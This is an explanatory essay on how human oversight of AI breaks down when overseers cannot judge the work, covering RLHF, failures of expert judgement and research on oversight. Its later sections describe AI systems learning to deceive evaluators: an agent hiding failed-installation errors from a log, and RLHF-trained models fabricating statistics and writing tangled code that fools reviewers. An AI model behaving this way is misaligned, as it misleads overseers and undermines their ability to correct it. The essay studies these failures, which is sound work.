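# Critical failures of human judgement beyond human comprehension, and what they mean for the oversight of advanced AI

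## How AI oversight relies on human judgement

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people judge what an AI system does and using their judgements to train the system, approve its actions or correct it. The person or group who judges is called the overseer. Developers depend on overseers because nobody has managed to define a helpful answer or a responsible decision with a formula or a list of rules. But people can often recognise one when they see it, and most current methods for making AI systems behave well rely on that ability.

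Human oversight works as long as the overseer can tell good work from bad. It may not work when the overseer can't understand the work, and it becomes dangerous when the overseer doesn't notice this. How much damage follows depends on whether human judgement is used to train the system, to approve actions and releases, or to decide what the system should value.

### Judgement as a training signal

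Developers build a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. That gives it knowledge and fluency but no reliable tendency to be helpful or honest, so developers then adjust its behaviour. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human–AI Safety*, describe the predominant approach to safety as tuning a model's outputs to agree better with examples or feedback from people. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which goes roughly like this:

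1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. A person reads the answers and picks the better one. Developers collect a large number of these comparisons.
3. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the comparisons. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, which should be higher for answers that people prefer.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original model so that its answers get higher numbers from the reward model.

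The third step usually rests on a simple assumption about how scores relate to choices. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a three-point lead about 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In the fourth step, the algorithm raises the average score of the model's answers, usually minus a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point.

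Truth enters this procedure only through people's choices. The reward model extends those choices to millions of answers that no person will ever read. This makes the method affordable, but it also spreads raters' consistent mistakes beyond the examples they saw.

There is still a decent case for relying on people in this way. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from the AI company DeepMind, explicitly assumes that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. It cites machine learning's success with other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, given enough labelled examples. It adds that some intentions may have no precise formal definition, so learning from people could be the only way to capture them. But the comparison with cats and dogs holds only where people can label the examples correctly, as almost anyone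 can with cats. More labels will not help much if the people providing them can't tell, for example, whether a redesigned power grid will survive a storm.

A separate difficulty, according to Bajcsy and Fisac, is that nobody can determine an output's consequences from the output alone, because they depend on how people respond to it over time. A rater who compares two pieces of medical advice sees the wording but not what patients do with the advice a month later.

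### Judgement as a gate

Oversight also relies on human judgement after a system is built. A company may require a person's approval before the system takes certain actions, such as sending a payment, deleting files or changing the code of a live service. Engineers call this keeping a human in the loop. Before that, executives and officials decide whether to release the model.

Training pools thousands of comparisons, so no single one matters much, but each approval at a gate takes effect by itself, and one bad approval can be enough to cause harm. However, a reviewer at a gate can refuse or ask for more time, while raters comparing two answers usually have to choose one, even if they can't understand either.

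That option only helps if the reviewer sees a reason to use it. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, an essay from November 2025, argues that solving the safety problems leaders understand can leave less time for the ones they don't. If leaders hold back a powerful system until researchers solve these "legible" problems, faster progress on them brings the release forward. On this reasoning, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for reducing existential risk, while making an obscure problem understandable is almost as good as solving it. Obscure problems also tend to be neglected, since what puzzles leaders and policymakers is likely to puzzle researchers and funders too.

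The argument depends on leaders delaying release until known problems are solved. If competition pushes them to release systems anyway, then solving a known problem is simply good, and the paradox mostly disappears. A weaker claim is still true in either case, which is that people deciding whether to release a system screen for the dangers they can understand.

### Judgement as the source of values

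Even a perfectly obedient system needs a goal, which people also supply. The same person could provide both the goal and the training signal, but the two are distinct. Participants in an early discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place, illustrated this with a search company. The overseer might be an engineer at the company, whose verdicts teach the system how to help, but what counts as help would depend on the wishes of the user, a visitor to the company's website.

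Poor judgement by raters and poor judgement by users call for different remedies. A company can train its raters better, hire experts, or have raters check one another. It can't replace the user with a more competent one, because the system is supposed to serve the user's wishes. If an AI system offers someone choices that no human has ever faced, and that person chooses badly, it is unclear who has the standing to overrule them. A better understanding of how people deliberate might help, as might systems that help users work out what they want, but neither is quality control in the ordinary sense.

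### Ordinary errors and critical failures

People who judge AI systems make mistakes constantly, but most of these mistakes do little harm. Raters get tired, misread a sentence or click the wrong button. Training can work despite these errors because they go in different directions and tend to cancel out over many judgements.

Suppose 90% of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B, but every rater accidentally reverses their choice 20% of the time. The share who choose A is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. In the formula above, A's lead shrinks from about 2.2 points to about 1.0, but A still scores higher, as it would with any rate of accidents below one half. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate steadier.

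Now suppose A is right and B contains a serious flaw that most raters can't see. B also reads better, so 80% of raters choose it. Further comparisons then strengthen the reward model's preference for the wrong answer instead of averaging the error out. Adding a second and third rater doesn't help if they miss the flaw for the same reason.

A mistake of this kind can do little harm. Raters might consistently favour answers that are too long, which wastes readers' time, but a developer who notices can fix it. A *critical failure of judgement* is a confident human verdict so wrong that acting on it does severe or irreversible harm. The confidence adds to the danger because people who feel sure see no reason to ask for help. Someone who receives a contract in a language they can't read knows they need a translator, but someone who receives a fluent summary of a technical argument may feel that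 they understand the argument when they understand only the summary.

A reviewer's accuracy rate, the usual measure of how good they are, is also less useful when mistakes can be severe. A reviewer who is right 99 times out of 100 is excellent if the remaining mistake takes an afternoon to fix. If that mistake can't be undone, the 99% rate is almost no help in deciding whether to trust the oversight arrangement.

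A case is safe if it falls within the *comprehensible region*, the range of situations in which a person's judgement is reliable. This region varies between people and tasks, and time, training or good tools can widen it. The term "region" is a simplification, since judgement may become unreliable gradually as situations change in one way and suddenly as they change in another. Nobody knows the boundary in advance, and people usually discover it by crossing it and seeing what went wrong. This is a terrible way to learn about mistakes that nobody can repair, though it is tolerable for others.

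### Where the question came from

In 2018 the writer Wei Dai objected that DeepMind's reward modelling agenda did not account for how humans themselves can be unsafe. A DeepMind researcher agreed that the problem was important, and wrote that anyone who puts a human in the loop has to be confident that the human will at least realise when their judgement is unreliable, and will then defer to some fallback or ask for help. But the agenda set that problem aside to focus on aligning one system with one user, which its proponents considered the hardest technical part. Dai doubted that the two problems could be separated so neatly, arguing that without an account of how humans are unsafe, it is hard even to say what aligning a system with a user would mean.

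Dai developed the point in two short LessWrong posts, of 13 and 16 December 2018. In the first, Dai proposed that many AI safety problems probably have counterparts in humans, so designers shouldn't assume that people are safe and then try to show that adding an AI system to a team of people keeps the team safe. Dai saw an opportunity as well as a threat, since designers might build AI systems that support people's moral and philosophical reflection, or that ultimately answer to idealised humans in familiar and supportive surroundings.

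The later post describes two ways AI could damage people's values. A system that is trying to help might do so by accident, for instance by giving its users power faster than their moral development can keep up, or by producing arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Other systems might do so on purpose. Dai thought attackers would have the advantage, because an attacker can easily measure whether the target has changed their mind, while a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information. Dai suspected that both problems arise because human values make sense only under fairly familiar conditions.

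Dai complained that earlier attempts to raise the subject had mostly met with silence. The comments under the December posts suggest that people had reasons for this other than rejecting the basic claim. One commenter thought that anyone hoping to improve safety in step with AI capabilities could leave the problem to the future. Another accepted that people behave badly on some inputs but thought their own work, on how to make AI systems try to do what their operators want, was a better use of their time.

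The vocabulary comes from a reply by Vanessa Kosoy, who researches mathematical models of learning. Kosoy agreed that humans might have "critical failures of judgement" in situations outside some space of what is "comprehensible", and called these a special case of the "corrupt states" in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, a post from October 2017. In a corrupt state, the human advisor and the reward signal both stop being reliable. Kosoy's wording is usefully broader than Dai's, which was mainly about values, because a failure of judgement could also concern a matter of fact, such as whether a plan will work.

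Leaving all this to the future was defensible in 2018, when a competent person could check most of what AI systems produced. It is much harder to defend now. By December 2026, AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A reviewer with half an hour can't redo a day's work, and most reviewers couldn't follow the proofs even if they had a year to study them.

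Mathematics is comparatively easy to check because proof-checking software can verify every step of a formal proof without anyone understanding it, although a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Software is harder to check because tests catch only failures in the cases they cover. No checker exists for a corporate strategy, or for an argument that the next AI system is safe to release, so someone has to judge whether it is sound.

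### Three families of remedy

Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods meant to let people supervise systems whose work they could not evaluate unaided. Debate and amplification, two of the main proposals, are intended to turn a question people can't judge into one they can. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them, in the hope that recognising a flaw an opponent points out is easier than finding it alone. Amplification answers a hard question by splitting it into parts that people can handle with help from AI.

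The remaining family relies on a bounded advisor, a human or an AI trusted only within set limits on when the system consults it or what it may say. *New paper* (2019), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes Kosoy's version. In it, a learning algorithm occasionally hands a decision to an outside advisor to avoid traps, which are irreversible states that destroy long-term value.

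## Why people misjudge situations they cannot comprehend

A person who cannot comprehend a situation may lack a crucial fact, the time to check, useful experience, or a settled view of what would be good. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. For example, a better understanding of physics helps someone who has misunderstood how a bomb works, but not someone who would need thousands of years to inspect a set of contracts.

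### An unknown process is at work

On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The designers' best guess for its yield was 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, gives their estimated range as 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

The Castle Bravo test team fired the bomb from a bunker on an island they expected to be upwind and safe from fallout. Within an hour, radiation drove them into the bunker's most heavily shielded room, where they waited until evening to be rescued. Nobody had evacuated the inhabited atolls to the east. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) describes grave sickness among nearby Marshall Islanders, the contamination of 23 Japanese fishermen, and islands that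 stayed uninhabitable for years. Both the yield estimate and the weather forecast were wrong, and a bomb that explodes on a coral reef throws up far more fallout than one that explodes high in the air.

The usual explanation for the yield, that an unknown process spoiled a careful calculation, appears to be false. The bomb's fuel contained both natural forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7, and on this account the designers treated lithium-7 as practically inert. High-energy neutrons can in fact split lithium-7 and release tritium, a potent fusion fuel, and the extra tritium supposedly made the explosion far bigger.

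Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, reject the lithium-7 explanation. They work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. They agree that physicists knew little about the reaction at the time. One of the first papers to measure it came out on the day of the test, and the known size of the effect grew more than sixfold by July. But when Los Alamos scientists recalculated the explosion with modern software, they found that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. Colleagues at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, got similar results with their own programs. Bates and Chadwick suspect the original calculations had some other flaw, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, and think the real reason may never be fully understood.

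So the designers' calculation left something out or got something wrong, and seventy years later nobody has shown what. Yet the lithium story spread through popular histories and even Los Alamos's internal documents. This makes it harder to learn from the mistake than the familiar version suggests. People can discover that a situation was beyond their understanding and still misjudge where their understanding ended, especially if a neat explanation is available.

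Bravo was the first of six tests in the series, and the designers revised their estimates for the others after it. The figures from the Nuclear Weapon Archive are in megatons, with the estimated range in brackets:

| Test | Original estimate | Estimate after Bravo | Actual yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 6 (4–8) | – | 15 |
| Romeo | 4 (1.5–7) | 8 (1.5–15) | 11 |
| Koon | 1 (0.33–2.5) | 1.5 (0.33–4) | 0.11 |
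| Union | 3–4 (1–6) | 5–10 (1–18) | 6.9 |
| Yankee | – | 9.5 (7.5–15) | 13.5 |
| Nectar | 1.8 (1–2.5) | 2–3 (1–5) | 1.69 |

Four of the five revised ranges contained the actual yield, compared with one of the five original ranges, mostly because the revised ranges were wider. But the designers also raised every central estimate, which made the estimates for Nectar and Koon less accurate. Koon was a dud that reportedly failed because of a simple design flaw. The designers didn't know why their original estimates had been wrong, and widening the ranges was a good response because it didn't require them to know. When they raised the estimates, they assumed that the next surprise would resemble the last one.

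### Checking would take too long

Sometimes people have all the relevant facts and still can't work out what follows from them. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) gives a mathematical example based on the kind of mortgage investments that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

A shorter version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* explains collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) using the example of a bank that owns 100 mortgages. Each mortgage pays $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults. The bank sells investors a claim on the first $80 million that comes in and keeps the rest. If each borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting, independently of the others, the investors get their full $80 million unless more than 20 borrowers default, which has a less than one in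 a thousand chance of happening.

Now suppose the bank sells a large number of these products, built from many classes of loans. Some classes are "lemons", whose loans always default. The bank knows which ones they are. Buyers know only roughly how many to expect. In the model, a good loan defaults half the time, and a product built from $D$ loans pays out as long as the number of defaults stays below

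$$\frac{D}{2} + t\sqrt{D}$$

The first term is the number of defaults to expect if every loan is good. The second is a safety margin, whose size depends on the chosen number $t$. If the bank assigns loans to products at random, the lemons spread out thinly and the margins absorb them.

A dishonest bank can instead concentrate the lemons in some of the products. It doesn't need many, because the safety margin, like the chance variation in the number of defaults, grows only with the square root of $D$. In a pool of 10,000 loans, a few hundred extra lemons can make a product that looks very safe quite likely to fail.

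Buyers can see which loans went into which product, so in principle they can catch this by checking whether any possible set of lemon classes turns up suspiciously often in some group of products. Random assignment would almost never produce such a pattern. But with 100 classes, 20 of them lemons, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets. A computer that tested a billion sets a second would need about 17,000 years to test them all.

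Computer scientists conjecture that no efficient method exists for this task. It amounts to finding an unusually dense patch hidden in a random network, which some of them consider hard enough to base encryption on. The result depends on that conjecture, which is a more specialised assumption than P ≠ NP.

If the conjecture is right, buyers have to treat rigged and honest products alike, so they either pay too much for the rigged ones or too little for the honest ones. An honest bank also can't easily show that its products aren't rigged, because there seems to be no simple way to prove that a network contains no dense patch. In some versions of the model, buyers can't prove tampering even after they have lost their money.

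This doesn't show that any bank did so before 2008, and Arora and colleagues concede that testing their theory against historical data may be difficult. The result is interesting because the buyers can't find the problem even though they have the right model of the risks, see every transaction, and can be as sophisticated as any investment bank. An overseer who reviews a huge body of code written by an AI system could be in the same position if the system had hidden a flaw in it.

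The paper also describes products that nobody can rig in this way, at least in the simple setting. People who can't inspect something as it stands may still be able to insist on a version they can inspect.

### Nobody corrected the intuition

Few overseers attempt calculations like these. Most read an answer and get a sense of whether it's right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when professionals can trust that sense. Kahneman had built his career on experiments in which intuition failed, and Klein on studies of firefighters and others whose intuition worked remarkably well. They expected to disagree but agreed on most points.

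In their account, skilled intuition is a form of recognition. Something in the situation calls up a pattern from memory, and the pattern supplies the answer. Skilled intuition requires stable relationships between what people can observe and what happens next, and people need long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn those relationships.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though they couldn't at first say how. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' predictions for years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Fighting a fire in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding fails the second condition. There may be signs that the building is about to collapse,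 but the firefighter has had no chance to learn them.

Misleading feedback is worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often felt that certain patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling their tongues without washing hands between patients, and so infected them. When they fell ill, each case seemed to confirm the physician's skill at diagnosis.

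People who rate AI answers for a living may get plenty of practice, but they seldom learn how the advice turned out. A company can give them quick feedback by scoring how often they agree with their colleagues, which teaches them to predict their colleagues' ratings. If the raters all share a blind spot, they will make the same mistakes and still score highly.

### Values give no answer

There was a correct answer about the bomb's yield and about whether the patients had typhoid, but in other situations it's unclear what a correct judgement would be. In the discussion under the first of the December 2018 posts, Dai imagines a player discovering that a game on a very powerful computer has accidentally evolved a species of artificial creatures that seem sentient. The player then has to judge whether it's all right to shut the game down, whether saving it first makes a difference, and how identical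 copies of the creatures should count.

Dai doubted that anyone's gut feelings could answer such questions, because people acquired those feelings in a very narrow range of circumstances. Leaving the game running isn't a safe choice for the player either, since it could waste resources that might do more good elsewhere.

One commenter tried to answer with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who opposes irreversibly destroying knowledge and unique perspectives. In Aaronson's view, deleting the last copy of a digital person is wrong because it deprives everyone else of an irreplaceable store of experience. This principle clearly implies that shutting the game down without saving it is wrong, but that saving it first is fine as long as someone might resume it.

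Dai then applied the principle to a universe that consists of two isolated computers with one creature living in each, where one creature can blow up the other's computer for a small reward. The victim's experiences were never available to anyone else, so the principle gives no reason not to do it. In a second version, the first creature can observe the other, which is suffering terribly with no end in sight. Now the principle favours keeping the sufferer alive as a source of knowledge. The commenter replied that the principle was never meant for every imaginable case. That is a reasonable defence, but in making it the commenter conceded Dai's point that moral rules that work in ordinary life can give absurd results elsewhere.

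Another participant asked how a person's values could be mistaken at all. An image classifier that labels a cat as a dog is wrong about the cat, the participant argued, but if the goal is to follow someone's values, those values seem to set the standard. Dai admitted having no formal answer, but thought that people's values lead to more or less random judgements outside familiar conditions, and that it seems wrong to treat a random judgement as what someone really wants.

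This is the most speculative of the four causes, since no experiment can settle it. But it matters a great deal for remedies, because more information and better checking can bring an overseer closer to a right answer only if one exists.

### Rejecting what is good

Most discussion of oversight is about people approving bad things, but people also reject good things they don't understand. A well-known example comes from the board game Go.

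In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. On move 37 of the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely played in such a position. Expert commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo had calculated that a human would choose it about once in 10,000 times. The program won the game and the match, and professionals who studied the move later came to admire it.

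Winning a game doesn't prove that every move in it was good. But AlphaGo could find this move because its training rewarded winning. If training had rewarded the approval of expert commentators instead, it would have steered AlphaGo away from the move.

Go players also find out who won within a few hours. In most other fields, nobody carries out a proposal that the overseer has rejected, so nobody learns whether it would have worked. An overseer who approves a bad plan may see it fail. Experience can therefore make overseers more cautious without making them better at telling good proposals from bad ones.

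### Why confidence doesn't fall

People often don't realize when they have failed to understand a situation, which makes their misjudgements more dangerous. Kahneman and Klein report that confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, regardless of its quality. Five documents that all repeat the same poor source can therefore be more convincing than two good ones that partly conflict. A long AI-written report whose sections all support one another can inspire confidence in the same way, even if it is false.

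People can't distinguish a skilled intuition from a guess by how it feels, because both simply come to mind. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt strongly that he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments were close to worthless, yet his sense of understanding each new candidate remained as strong as before.

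Checking a judgement often helps, but it takes effort, and people don't reliably do it even when it's easy. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people immediately think of 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20. About half the students at top American universities and around 90% at somewhat less selective ones got it wrong, though a few seconds of arithmetic would have shown them the mistake.

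Real expertise can add to the problem because it is usually patchy. An auditor may be excellent with accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud, and a financial analyst may know a company thoroughly but be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Success at one task makes people confident about related ones, and Kahneman and Klein note that both professionals and those observing them have trouble seeing where the skill ends. A brilliant programmer reviewing an AI system's argument about its own safety may likewise not notice that the task requires skills they lack.

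### How small is the comprehensible region?

Machine learning systems have two similar weaknesses. A system that does well on data like its training data can fail on other kinds of data, a problem called *distribution shift*. People can also often make a system fail on purpose by constructing an *adversarial example*. For instance, changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier confidently label a photo of a panda as a gibbon. Dai argued that people probably have both weaknesses, in their values as well as their beliefs.

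Dai once thought of people's mistakes in odd cases as something like software bugs, but came to think that humans "only behave sensibly in a small, hard to define region", with bad behaviour all around it. If Dai is right, trusting an overseer's judgement in any unfamiliar situation requires a positive reason, whereas if failures were isolated bugs, it would be enough to have no particular reason for doubt.

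Rohin Shah, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, thought the analogy between people and image classifiers was weaker than it looks. He expected quick, intuitive value judgements to go horribly wrong outside present-day circumstances, but said that people can also reason explicitly and often know what they don't know, which should help them notice when something is wrong. He added that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from those in which humans evolved. Adversarial examples, by contrast, make image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to ones they handle correctly.

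Kahneman and Klein count the ability to recognise that a situation is abnormal as a mark of real expertise. Good physicians sometimes realise that a case fits no familiar category and start a deliberate search for the diagnosis, and weather forecasters and engineers tend to refuse questions outside their field. But this ability depends on noticing something odd in the situation, and an abnormal case that looks ordinary may offer nothing to notice. Kahneman and Klein found that people, including experts, are much worse at telling which of their own intuitions to trust.

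Dai answered that explicit reasoning also has adversarial examples, which are arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, since people feel confused when the two disagree. However, both can err in the same direction, as when someone badly wants a conclusion to be true, or someone can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. Dai suggested that in Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults, human persuaders had already overcome this safeguard, and doubted that it would hold against stronger pressure. Explicit reasoning might still reach the right answer eventually, given enough time and discussion with friendly people, but perhaps only for the few who are especially good at it.

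Another commenter trusted intuition more than reflection, arguing that if a grand theory of society implies that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, the gut feeling against mass killing should win. This is a good argument for keeping both intuition and reflection as checks. It is less helpful for the game with the sentient creatures, where people's gut feelings may conflict or be missing.

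Paul Christiano, who developed the idea of amplification, raised a more practical objection. He accepted the basic claim but asked what else the comparison with machine learning contributed, because the details of the problem and the available solutions seemed quite different. That seems right, and it makes Dai's analogy more useful as a warning than as a source of remedies. Engineers can retrain a classifier on thousands of adversarial examples, but nobody can do that to a person. A person can, however, sleep on a decision, consult a colleague or walk away from a manipulative conversation.

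Some parts of Dai's claim are better supported than others. Nobody in the exchange disputed that people sometimes fail badly in unfamiliar situations. The claim that the region is "small" is much harder to defend. No one has measured it, and it isn't obvious how anyone could, since there is no agreed way to count possible situations. The claim that the region is "hard to define" is the best supported. The bomb's yield fell far outside the range its designers gave, and buyers would see no difference between rigged CDOs and honest ones.

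Shah is also right about how far explicit reasoning has reached, but that success came mostly in communities that had time and could run experiments. Physicists took decades to understand atoms, and discarded many plausible theories when measurements contradicted them. A reviewer with half an hour and no experiment to run can't count on the same success. Unlike atoms, an AI system trained on human approval also adapts to what its judges find convincing.

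## How training on human approval selects for undetected errors

Training on human approval also rewards wrong answers that look right, so an AI system's mistakes can become harder to catch even if nobody intends it. The damage depends largely on the *false approval rate*, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer accepts as right.

### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose a system produces 100 outputs, 50 right and 50 wrong, and the overseer accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. That makes 45 right outputs and 10 wrong ones, so 18% of the accepted outputs are wrong. If training then leads the overseer to accept 60% of the wrong outputs and nothing else changes, the overseer accepts 30 wrong outputs, and 40% of the accepted outputs are wrong.

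In general, if $w$ is the share of outputs that are wrong, $f$ the false approval rate and $a$ the share of right outputs that the overseer accepts, then the wrong share of accepted outputs is

$$\frac{wf}{wf + (1-w)a}$$

On a harder task, 90% of the outputs might be wrong to begin with. At the same two false approval rates, 67% and 86% of the accepted outputs would then be wrong. At the lower rate, the overseer is as perceptive as before but accepts 18 wrong outputs and only 9 right ones, because there are so few right ones to accept.

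Approval rises in both examples, from 55% to 75% on the easier task and from 27% to 63% on the harder one, but the system's accuracy does not improve. A developer who looks only at approval would conclude that training had worked.

But the false approval rate can also rise when training improves the outputs. Suppose 40 of the original 50 wrong outputs contain obvious errors, of which the overseer accepts 5%, and the other 10 contain subtle errors, of which the overseer accepts 80%, giving the 20% rate above. If training turns all the outputs with obvious errors into right answers, only the subtle errors remain, so the false approval rate rises to 80%, but only 9% of accepted outputs are wrong. If training instead makes the obvious errors subtle, the false approval rate is also 80%, but 47% of accepted outputs are wrong. The overseer approves 89 outputs in the first case and 85 in the second,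 so it is hard to tell from approvals alone whether training has fixed the errors or hidden them.

Much therefore depends on whether the system finds it easier to be right or to look right.

### When the overseer sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when the overseer has incomplete information. In the paper's model, the AI system sees everything relevant, while the overseer sees only some of it, such as a log file. The overseer forms a belief about what probably happened and rates the system accordingly. Standard RLHF treats these ratings as if the overseer had seen everything. With unlimited data, it therefore selects the policy (the rule by which the system chooses its actions) that looks best to the overseer, which may not be the best policy.

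Write $J$ for the average true value of a policy and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for the average value it appears to have. The overseer can overestimate the system on some occasions and underestimate it on others. If $\bar{E}^{+}$ is the average overestimate and $\bar{E}^{-}$ the average underestimate, then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^{+} - \bar{E}^{-}$$

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour by comparison with the policy that is truly best:

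- *Deceptive inflation* means that the system looks better than the best policy and the overseer overestimates it more.
- *Overjustification* means that the system is worse than the best policy and the overseer underestimates it less. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan the next step.

Their main theorem covers cases where the same events always produce the same observations. If the policy that looks best is not the best policy, the one RLHF selects must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The selected policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, so the selected policy must have a higher overestimate, a lower underestimate or both.

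In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The CUDA installation works half the time. The agent can add a short command that keeps error messages out of the log, which the overseer reads afterwards. A successful installation is worth 11 points, stopping after the drivers is worth 1, a visible failure is worth −4 and a hidden failure is worth −5. When the log mentions only the drivers, the overseer thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there or hid a failure, so the overseer rates the log at −2, the average of 1 and −5.

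| What the agent does | True average value | Value as it looks to the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to install CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF selects for hiding failures, even though this overseer is already fairly suspicious. With these values, hiding a failure earns more reward than disclosing it unless the overseer is more than 83% sure that a missing line means a hidden failure.

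A more suspicious overseer can also lead RLHF to select the wrong behaviour. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten and the overseer is 90% sure that a missing line means a hidden failure. The agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 point, but the overseer would value an honest log of that at −4.4. RLHF therefore selects attempting the installation openly, which is worth −2.5 on average, because the log then shows that the agent isn't hiding a failure.

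The theorem describes the end point of training with unlimited data, which real training never reaches. It also depends on the overseer's beliefs staying fixed. An overseer who knew exactly how the system behaves, and reasoned perfectly, would rate it correctly on average even without seeing the log. Real overseers could get closer to this by learning that a system tends to hide failures, but they would first have to uncover some hidden failures.

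### Correcting for what the overseer believed

If evaluators' errors come from false beliefs, a developer might be able to correct for them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. A developer who knew what the evaluators believed could treat those rewards as approval of grasping, which is what the evaluators meant to reward.

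Lang and Forré also cover overseers who see everything but don't understand it. One of their examples is code with a security vulnerability. Suppose that valid code is worth 3 points to the overseer and a vulnerability subtracts 10. An overseer who misses the vulnerability in a piece of code gives it 3. If the overseer never spots a vulnerability in any of the examples, the ratings contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are. They are equally consistent with a reward function that rewards vulnerabilities and one that penalizes them.

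If the overseer notices a vulnerability in just one more piece of valid code and rates that code −7, comparing this rating with the earlier code's 3 shows that the overseer deducts 10 points for a vulnerability. Given the information that the overseer missed the flaw in the earlier code, a learning algorithm can then lower that code's score from 3 to −7. The overseer still misreads the earlier code, but the error no longer distorts the training.

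This is clever, but it relies on the overseer recognising every relevant kind of flaw at least some of the time. It might therefore help with flaws that people often overlook, but not with kinds of flaw that nobody recognises, the kinds one would expect well outside the comprehensible region.

Lang and Forré's proposal also requires knowing what the overseer believed about each output. They suggest getting this from a large AI model, for example by instructing it to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version that might have similar blind spots. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and report no experiments. Lang and colleagues had earlier tested the basic idea on four toy problems, using a simulated overseer whose beliefs they knew exactly. The method found the best policy in three, once by luck, while ordinary RLHF found it in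 none.

### The first direct experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of RLHF on human evaluators, using two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a model read a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

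Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers in the reading task. They had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

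For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model against a reward model fitted to human ratings of similar arguments, and another against a reward model fitted to general preferences between chatbots' answers. They didn't have enough human ratings of programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. They did this to imitate their evaluators, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

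| Task and reward | Rise in approval | False approval rate before RLHF | False approval rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rates could not have risen just because training fixed the obvious errors and left the subtle ones.

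The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier. But the models had become better at making up statistics and at keeping a wrong argument consistent. Their programs were also more tangled, so evaluators relied on tests instead of following the logic. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program the model wrote for the same problem before RLHF passed 58.3% of them, and its mistake was easy to find.

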